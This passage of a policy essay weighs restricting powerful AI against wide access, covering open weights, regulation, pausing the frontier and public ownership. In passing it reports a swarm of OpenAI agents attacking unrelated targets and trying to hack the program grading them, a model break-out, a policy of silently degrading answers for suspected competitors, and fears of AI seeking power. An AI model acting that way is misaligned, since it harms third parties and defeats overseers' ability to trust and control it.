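Korinek and Vipra warn that this may not last. In many digital platform markets, companies competed fiercely and made heavy losses for years before most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. When the price is close to *c*, no company recovers *F*, so those with the richest backers can hold out longest. Some smaller AI companies had already dropped out of the competition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million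 for a licence.

### Three feedback loops

Economies of scale favour whoever is largest at a given moment. Supporters of wide access also point to feedback loops that could make a lead last from one model to the next.

In one feedback loop, a company with more customers earns more, buys more chips and trains a better model, which attracts more customers. Scaling laws reduce the risk, because the company can use them to estimate the gain before it pays for the chips. Chips also attract researchers, who like to work where they can train the largest models, so new companies often have to hire from the leaders and pay extra, as Korinek and Vipra point out. Outside investment weakens the loop by letting newcomers spend money they have not yet earned. But few investors can supply billions, and several of those who do are large technology companies with their own AI businesses.

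Data creates a second feedback loop. Developers learn where a model fails from people's conversations with it, and can use those conversations to train the next version. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard gives the example of Google, which uses AI to make its products harder to leave, which gives it more data to improve its AI.

This loop is probably weaker for language models than it was for search engines or social networks. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that extra data can help a lagging company more than the leader if the value of each addition falls quickly enough. For example, if quality rises by one point with every tenfold increase in conversations, a newcomer going from 1 million to 10 million gains as much as a leader going from 100 million to 1 billion.

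In the third loop, AI speeds up the research that improves AI. A laboratory with better models can write code and test ideas faster, and so reach the next model sooner. A simple equation shows when this helps a leader to pull away:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ˣ

Here *A* is a laboratory's capability and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises. The constant *k* stands for other influences on that speed, such as chips and staff. The exponent *x* measures how much a rise in capability speeds up further progress, after allowing for the tendency of easy discoveries to come first. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional rate of growth, *kA*ˣ⁻¹. When *x* is above 1, this rate rises with capability, so the leader grows faster in percentage terms than anyone behind it. When *x* is below 1, the rate falls as capability rises, and the follower gains on the leader.

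Suppose the leader has a capability of 2, the follower has 1, and *k* is 0.1 a year for both:

| Value of *x* | Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Leader's proportional lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14.1% | 10% | Grows |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | Stays at two to one |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 10% | Shrinks |

The equation also implies something about time. If two laboratories have the same *k* and *x*, the follower moves along the same path as the leader with a fixed delay. A laboratory that is a year behind stays a year behind, whatever the value of *x*. But if *x* is above 1, each year brings more progress than the last, so the same delay leaves the follower proportionally further behind. A capability lag that stays constant in months does not therefore show that the leader's advantage is constant. (With *x* above 1 the equation also makes capability infinite by a certain date, so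 it can only describe a limited period.)

Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop, and they write that the leader can pull away as long as the difficulty of further progress does not rise too fast. Nobody has a reliable figure for *x*. Google reported in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, puts Anthropic's share at 80%. These figures suggest that the loop exists, but they are weak evidence of its strength, because a laboratory that writes code faster may still have to wait for chips and experimental results.

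The equation leaves out what a follower can learn from the leader through published papers, departing staff or distillation. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring companies to share research results and quickly give outsiders access to their most capable tools. Keeping a model secret has the opposite effect, because the model speeds up only its developer's research.

Even so, Korinek and Vipra write that if AI came to pose serious safety risks, governments might have to give up some competition to prevent greater harm.

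### When rulers no longer need people

A monopoly on AI would be unlike earlier monopolies if AI could do most of the work people do. Several leading laboratories say they want to build a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Korinek and Vipra observe that the market for such a system would be the entire economy, and expect its owners to gain social and political power as well.

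*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why the usual checks on power might then fail. People influence governments and companies openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because governments and companies need them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that this need pushed states to educate their people and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they may refuse an order.

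AI could end that need even if no rights are repealed. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors have done so. Wages then make up a smaller share of the economy, and the state gets more of its revenue from AI profits. An army or police force that relies on machines has fewer members who might disobey, which is also why some writers fear AI-enabled coups. Even if elections continue, the government has less to lose by ignoring voters.

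States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxes, so they can be less responsive to citizens, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would protect people from poverty, but it would not restore their influence, because they would depend on a state that needed very little from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live well but have little say in decisions, and a worse one in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

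This strengthens the case against concentrated control, since railway and oil companies at least needed workers and customers. But it does not by itself justify wide access. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each company and state hands more decisions to AI because its rivals do. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen, and wider access could increase the number of rivals. Having a copy of a model also would not make its owner's labour necessary again. If everybody had the same model, the hardware to run it would be scarce, and the hardware's owners could collect most of the income. To restore people's bargaining power, supporters of wide access would probably have to spread the ownership of compute, or its earnings, as well as the models.

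*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. If they are right, rulers will need people's cooperation for longer. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

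### Use, research and weights

People who agree that concentrated AI is dangerous often want different kinds of access. Some want wider use, so that every business, school and hospital can afford a good model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that forecasts of higher productivity assume broad access to powerful, affordable tools. A cheap subscription to a closed model can provide that access, but each new subscriber brings the seller revenue and data. Wider use alone may therefore strengthen the leading company.

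Wider research access means scientists outside the leading companies can examine the best models and have enough compute to build their own. It does not require anyone to publish weights. For example, a company could let a university team study a model's internal workings at a secure site without letting them take a copy.

Open weights widen access further, because people can use and change a model without asking anyone, but the developer still decides whether to publish its next one. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it made its money from advertising and partly because it had started late. The Llama licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting. A company that publishes weights for commercial reasons can stop when its business changes.

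Some advocates care most about the inputs to AI. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) identifies data, compute and models as the three places where a few companies could block everyone else, and calls for access to them on equal terms. To illustrate the risk of dependence, it notes that hundreds of applications faced expensive changes when OpenAI altered how other programs connected to GPT-3.5.

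A 2024 essay from the think tank Chatham House argues that governments should pay for public alternatives, such as supercomputing centres and publicly owned models, because few other institutions could compete with the largest companies. It also says that open development can serve people the large companies neglect. More than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, an open model released in 2022 that handles 46 languages.

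### Howard and the advantage of insiders

Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) opposes licences for frontier models, but its main argument applies to any rule that keeps weights from the public. It argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never be used for harm. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a limited service. The developer's staff still have the whole model and can retrain it for any purpose, study its internal workings and use it to build its successor. Their advantage over everyone else, including the officials who regulate them, grows as AI becomes more powerful.

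Howard then argues that others would also get hold of such a model. Anyone who wanted power would have a strong reason to steal the weights, bribe or blackmail someone who had them, or train a similar model, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Others would seek jobs at the companies or in the government departments that made the decisions. The "haves" would eventually include governments, large companies and organised criminals, while people who obeyed the rules would be the "have-nots". He expects such a large difference in power to end in violence or the subjection of whole societies.

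He also says that if AI turns out to be much less powerful than people fear, ordinary liability law can deal with most misuse and licences are unnecessary. Either way, he would regulate the use of AI instead of its development. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would protect dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

Later events have weakened some of the supporting claims. Howard argued that developing a model cannot cause harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The break-out of OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows that a model can do damage before its developer releases it. Howard also argued that society had plenty of time, citing an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Three years later, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government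 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Training costs have also risen, from about $100 million to billions. Far fewer outsiders can now match the insiders by training their own model, which makes Howard's main worry more serious. But publishing weights would only partly narrow the gap, because the insiders would still have more chips and often a newer model.

### Konwinski and the correction of errors

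Konwinski thinks that safety comes from correcting errors, and that many people do this better than a few. Medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He argues that if AI could endanger the whole species, more of the best researchers should be working on the problem. Yet the universities that produced many of the basic ideas have almost no access to the leading systems. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where scientists need approval from a few private companies to do important work.

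Konwinski's example is a policy at Anthropic under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected and the company reversed the policy. His main concern is that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make, rather than that it decided badly.

He proposes a research commons, an institution funded by governments, philanthropists and industry, where scientists from universities and companies would share state-of-the-art models and frontier-scale compute. He does not ask for "openness at all costs". He accepts that the commons would have less to spend than the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to new model designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook. His precedent is the internet, which began as a research network. Large telecommunications and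 computing companies had good reason to close it, but it stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on without permission.

Aviation supports only part of this argument. Investigators publish the causes of crashes so that everybody can learn from them, but nobody may build an airliner and sell tickets without official approval. New medicines also need approval. Both fields combine open criticism with strict control of use, so a person can accept Konwinski's point about research without wanting anyone to publish dangerous weights. Correcting errors also requires that people survive them. An air crash that kills hundreds can make later flights safer, but some of the catastrophes that Bostrom describes would leave few people alive to learn from them.

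A research commons could answer this objection by admitting only vetted researchers to its most dangerous work. Scientists would still need permission, but from a public body instead of a company.

### Gladstein and models that nobody can switch off

Research access would do little for a dissident hiding from her government. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines such a person using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, her questions stay there, and no company or government can withdraw the model. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

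Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation. The activists have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways for people to communicate when the internet goes down. They rarely have enough money or staff, so an assistant that can write software and reports makes a large difference.

The models that best protect privacy are currently often too weak. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone cannot run the assistants activists need, and that local AI is still in its early stages. More capable open-weight models may need specialised hardware. An activist who rents that hardware has to trust its owner, and may again have to provide a bank card.

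Her government can also download the same weights, and it probably has far more computers. Gladstein replies that authoritarian states already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so their opponents must use it too. This argument is persuasive where a state could build or buy an equivalent model anyway, but less so for a poor dictatorship that could not, because open weights might give its police capabilities they didn't have before.

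Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese dissident may therefore depend on a model from a company that has to obey the government she opposes. Her questions would stay private, but the answers might follow the official line. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave the field to China.

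Open weights also depend on a few rich companies. Gladstein reports that the chip company Nvidia acquired Hugging Face, a website where people download models. When Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights would shrink. An activist can keep a model she has already downloaded, but she might never get a better one if one or two companies stop supporting open weights.

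### The July 2026 letter

The largest public statement in favour of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July 2026. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. Willison reads it as an attempt to persuade the US government not to ban or limit open-weight models on safety grounds, a reasonable concern after the June order against Anthropic's models.

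The signatories include Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, though OpenAI signed late. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD also signed, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Baker's own firm, Atreides Management, and non-profit groups such as the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI. Because Google and OpenAI signed, Gladstein's complaint that the top American AI companies oppose open weights is hard to defend, at least as a description of their public positions.

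Much of the letter is about economics. It argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the price of a frontier model for every task. Competition then spreads to chips, cloud services and applications, and costs fall. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid being tied to one supplier.

The letter also argues for open weights on safety grounds. Outsiders may be unable to detect failures in a closed model, and an economy that relies on a few such models has single points of failure. More people can test an open-weight model, and defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers'. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including altered versions that are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

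The letter's main evidence is the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read open-source code, find the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in that way. Outsiders have to learn about a model by testing it and probing its internal workings. Having the weights helps them do this, but a flaw can remain hidden even when anyone is free to look for it.

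The signatories ask the government for more compute for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models, though they accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern. Anthropic wants action against industrial-scale distillation, so the two sides disagree mostly about which distillation to restrict and how broad the rules should be.

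Many of the signatories would gain from the policy they recommend. Chip and cloud companies earn more when more organisations run their own models, and companies that build applications would pay less for AI. Google and OpenAI sell closed models, and the letter contains no promise that any signatory will publish the weights of its best models. As with Anthropic's proposals, a commercial interest does not make the arguments wrong.

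Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects that two apparently opposed letters from the AI industry point towards the same future. Compute for start-ups would spread some of the power that comes from owning data centres. But the signatories do not ask for stricter merger reviews, limits on exclusive cloud contracts or any other check on the companies that own most of the computing power. Several of those companies signed the letter, which may help to explain the omission.

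## Positions that reject the choice

Scott, in his complaint about the two letters, is one of several writers who reject the choice between limiting powerful AI to a few holders and spreading it widely. Others want laws that constrain those few holders, defences that make wide access less dangerous, or a limit on what anybody builds. Most of them accept that both concentrating AI and spreading it are dangerous, but they think there are other options.

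### Rules that bind the powerful

On 15 August 2026, Amodei replied to Baker that Silicon Valley equates regulation with regulatory capture, and capture with concentrated power. He says people who reason this way underrate how much fair institutions can spread power out. At their best, he writes, institutions "vest power in ideas rather than people". He compares them to formal courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than a mob does.

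A judge applies a published rule and gives reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision, so the richer party doesn't automatically win. On this argument, an AI agency that could block only models that failed a published test would have less arbitrary power than a company that decides for itself who gets access.

SB 53, the California law that Amodei cites as favouring challengers, only partly exempts companies below its $500 million revenue threshold, although he says it exempts them completely. The statute defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety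 incidents. A start-up that has never trained a model of that size has none of these duties. Amodei has argued that Anthropic withheld its support until the bill exempted all but the biggest laboratories, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

Exemptions matter because compliance takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.2% of a $5 billion training budget but 10% of a $100 million one.

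Sacks charges Anthropic with using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In October he attacked a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million when a law passes will cost $10 million four years later, and many more companies will be able to afford it. This is less of a problem for SB 53, because its compute threshold is ten times higher and its strictest duties also depend on revenue.

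However, the more small developers a law exempts to avoid regulatory capture, the less it protects against the single reckless holder whom supporters of restriction fear. A company with $50 million in revenue and a model that can design pathogens is as dangerous as a much larger company with the same model.

Kahn defends regulation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, though Kahn concedes that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But a restaurant is cheap to open, so the example is weak evidence about AI, where entry costs billions even without rules.

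Companies can also capture regulators by knowing more than they do, and no revenue threshold prevents that. Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez argue in their essay on pgasawa's blog that regulation will fail as long as nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies that build them. Officials would have to rely on those companies to learn what is dangerous and how to test for it. Amodei also supports a body like FINRA, as Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. FINRA is the private organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision, so a version for AI would depend heavily on the industry's own experts.

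Investors who dislike regulation are not alone in making the charge of regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

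Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models and in August had annualised revenue of $65 billion, according to Kahn. Sacks and Baker are investors, and start-up investors gain when those companies have no compliance costs. The text of a proposed rule is therefore better evidence of its likely effect than anyone's account of the motives behind it.

Sacks also wants some check on AI companies. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. He thinks product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Courts enforce liability, so Sacks too relies on a formal institution to restrain powerful companies, the same one Amodei chose for his comparison. But victims can sue only after the harm occurs,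 and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

### Defence instead of denial

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would focus on protecting people from attacks. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than those that help them do harm.

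The damage from an attack depends on the attacker's abilities and the target's resistance. Restricting access reduces the attacker's abilities. Cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software increase the target's resistance, whether the attacker is a lone terrorist or a government. In the earlier formula, good defences lower *p* without reducing the number of holders. Buterin wants the defences themselves to be decentralised, because whoever ran a single central defence system could also use it to control the people it protected.

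The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support a similar policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but for different reasons. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, to non-proliferation. In their view, non-proliferation is hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training costs fall, and it makes society dependent on a few models, any of which could fail. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent much misuse. A request for a persuasive email could come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the model has no information to distinguish them. The recipient's email provider has a better chance of detecting fraud because it sees thousands of suspicious messages.

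In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (November 2026) described how fast AI had moved, from chatbots in 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what a model can do and how quickly society puts it to use, so this speed does not refute them. But slow adoption restrains attackers and defenders unequally. A hospital needs a budget, a contract and staff training before it can replace its old software, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, defenders may fall behind.

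*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that d/acc has a motivation problem, because it works only if its followers limit themselves to technologies that meet its criteria and give social approval to others who do the same. This culture would have to survive long after Buterin and his current followers are dead, and incentives may reshape it. Few ideas last that long, though religions, markets and democracy have. Builders would also need to know which technologies are defensive, and many, such as programs that find software flaws, can be used for both attack and defence.

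Buterin also wants safeguards beyond defence. If liability rules proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. That would require central control over chips, at least in an emergency. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that his more recent proposals include splitting model weights, widening defensive capacity and broadening access to open-weight models. If several organisations each held part of a model, none could run it alone, so each could veto its use. This would stop one organisation from misusing the model, but it would not protect outsiders if all the organisations agreed to misuse it.

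### Nobody should build it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks nobody should have the most powerful AI systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, for companies and states alike. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. A chess program is highly intelligent but not general, so it is not AGI. Aguirre would allow systems without the full combination, which he calls Tool AI, and expects them to deliver most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.

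Aguirre rejects the assumption that whoever holds powerful AI controls it. He thinks AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it", and that its makers could not control it for long because they could not understand or predict it. If he is right, publishing the weights would not fix the concentration of power, because people would only receive copies of a system that nobody controls. He also thinks that solving the alignment problem would not be enough. A handful of companies could run much of the economy through AI systems that did exactly as they were told, and those companies might then take over governments, or governments might take over the companies.

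Aguirre's plan starts with companies reporting how much compute they use to train and run their models. Governments would set hard caps on training compute, to limit how capable a model can become, and on operating compute, to limit how fast it can work. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Safe harbours would protect the makers of weaker or more limited systems. Developers would have to give extensive safety guarantees before starting to build the most dangerous systems. He considers enforcement feasible because only a few companies make the specialised chips, which could carry security features like those in phones. He accepts that humanity might one day decide together to build something more powerful.

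Enforcement is also the plan's weakest point. An authority that could measure and limit the computing in every large data centre would have more control over AI than any company has now. The plan would keep a few people from controlling AGI by giving officials the power to decide who may compute, and those officials would need checks of their own. The caps would also have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capable AI from the same compute.

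Governments would also be tempted to cheat on a halt. Amodei argues that one is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build the technology first. Aguirre replies that such a state would gain nothing, since AGI would take power from its makers too. But a leader who expects to control AGI still has a reason to build it in secret.

Even a successful ban would leave part of the dispute unsettled. A specialised biology model could design a virus without being autonomous or general, and somebody would still have to decide whether to make it available to everyone or only to a few vetted laboratories.

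Opponents of the race also disagree about what a careful company should do if its rivals refuse to stop. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) prefers a worldwide pause, ideally lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he favours Plan C, in which safety-minded companies have as long a lead as possible. They would pause together for as long as the lead allowed, use their most advanced models for alignment research, and release a superintelligence just before less careful rivals could. He opposes demanding that such companies stop unilaterally and raise awareness ("SURA"), because he thinks it would give up Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of a worldwide pause.

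Buterin thinks Plan C rests on the same reasoning as openly domineering plans, that we are the good guys and so should build the dangerous thing first. Outsiders would have to trust the companies to pause at the right moment and share the result. Plan C therefore returns to the case for restriction in nearly its purest form, in which the few who consider themselves the safest control the most powerful AI. But a unilateral stop would not prevent others from building it, and Alexander's question about what happens next would remain.

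### Limiting the frontier instead of access

Four days after the July letter on open weights, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for government help in slowing AI development. They warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than society can understand or control it. They wanted the slowdown to be international. Two AI policy nonprofits helped organise their letter, according to Scott. A slowdown would apply to what the leading companies build next, so it would not require anyone to take existing models away from the public.

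In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

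*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Two of its five principles limit the pace directly. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. The law would also bar companies from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The remaining principles cover risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators who would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors work inside banks. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

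The waiting period would weaken the feedback loop in which a laboratory's best model speeds up work on the next one, so it could appeal to people who fear concentration. If a leader with a six-month advantage waited 90 days after each new model and its follower never waited, nearly all of the lead would be gone after two models. Amodei accepts this consequence, at least within the United States. He wrote in August that pacing would hurt the frontier companies' business and help their challengers, including developers of open-weight models. But he also wants to stay ahead of China, the rival he fears most. He puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, so his plan keeps the controls on chip exports. The plan would therefore restrict who can build AI as well as how fast they can build it.

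Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause slows the public's access more than it slows the company. If releases fall further behind development, Anthropic's staff will have models further ahead of anything outsiders can use or study.

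Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. If AI were to move beyond human control after six more generations of models, as he assumes, waiting 14 days each time would delay that by 84 days. He compares Amodei to a man driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85 when he ought to stop. On the same assumption, the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei says would make a large difference. Häggström objects that Amodei will not wait that long unless his competitors have to do the same.

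On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026).

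To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text of *N* pieces and records the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Perplexity is then

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives three successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure suits a speed limit because it changes smoothly and developers can use scaling laws to estimate it before training.

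Perplexity is much less suitable as a measure of danger. Two models can predict text equally well even if one has had further training in breaking into computers. A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, by giving it better tools or more time to work. A limit based on perplexity alone would encourage companies to seek improvements that perplexity doesn't measure.

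Someone would also have to set the limits. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. A voluntary limit lasts only until one important company ignores it. Even if the limit held, slower companies would eventually catch up, and many developers would have models at the maximum permitted level. If a model at that level could help someone make a biological weapon, the argument over access would start again.

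### Public ownership

Scott says the July letter on open weights would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life. In his account, the other July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, would have the government manage the most advanced systems, and could make the companies that build them indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. He calls the result a "two-tier arrangement", in which everyone depends on AI and a small circle still owns its most powerful systems and infrastructure. Amodei also says that open weights shift power towards the owners of chips.

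This criticism of what the letters leave out does not show that either danger is imaginary. Pacing may even hurt the companies, since a six-week delay is long when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried, though. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of Amodei's November plan, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

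One way to change who owns AI is for the government to take equity in AI companies, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. David Sacks called this a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Fortune's page of articles about him. Shares would give the public part of the profits and perhaps some votes, but they would not by themselves let a university study a model or a small business afford one.

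Asawa and Gonzalez propose new public-interest institutions that would do research at the frontier, train scientists and advise governments. Like Konwinski's research commons, these institutions could share knowledge about frontier models without publishing every model. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions. They write that AI companies currently decide which outsiders get access, what those outsiders may study and when access ends. They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund the institutions permanently, because some frontier laboratories began with similar aims and changed their structure when they needed more money.

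A public institution that got much of its funding from AI companies might hesitate to criticise them. If the government provided all the funding, it could withdraw it or use the models for surveillance. Public ownership might still leave only a few people in charge.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because such systems already screen job applicants and help decide who gets a loan. Drawing on the separation of powers and federalism, they argue for institutions in which each actor can check the others. Applied to public AI, this would favour several independent institutions, perhaps under different governments and universities, over one national laboratory. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues restrict their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies,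 where a constitution already divides power; in a dictatorship, the dictator would control a publicly owned model.

### Which premises they reject

A person can hold several of these positions at once. Amodei wants both fair institutions and slower development of frontier AI, and Aguirre would combine the ban he proposes with public and non-profit development of Tool AI. But the positions involve rejecting different parts of the arguments for restricting and widening access.

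| Position | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Rules can bind the powerful | The premise, in the case for wide access, that nobody outside could stop a few holders |
| Build defences | The premise, in the case for restriction, that one malicious or reckless holder may be enough to cause a catastrophe |
| Nobody should build it | The premise in each case that compares only the few with the many, and the assumption that holders control what they hold |
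| Limit the frontier | The shared premise that holders can do great harm, in so far as it treats AI's capability and society's readiness as fixed |
| Own AI publicly | The premise that supervision makes a few companies safe, if they help write the rules, and the premise that many users can check one another, if they all depend on the same owners |

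## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Building better defences works only if defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same AI, and much of the case for wide access depends on this too. The July letter on open weights presents broad access as helping defenders, whereas Anthropic thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more from it. This is a disagreement about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology available to everyone helps attackers or defenders more.

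According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), people use the term "offense-defense balance" for several different outcomes, including how often attacks happen, how much damage they do and how difficult they are. These can move in opposite directions. If AI doubled the number of break-ins but cut the average recovery from a month to a day, attackers would succeed more often but do less harm overall. For a decision about access, the total harm matters more than the number of successful attacks.

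The alternative to wide access is usually restricted access, as in programmes such as Glasswing, which give vetted defenders a model that the public does not get. Widening access then adds attackers as well as the remaining defenders. Supporters of wide access therefore need to show that these extra defenders would prevent more harm than the extra attackers would cause. Showing that AI is useful for defence isn't enough, because the vetted defenders would have it anyway.

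### Why defenders might win in the end

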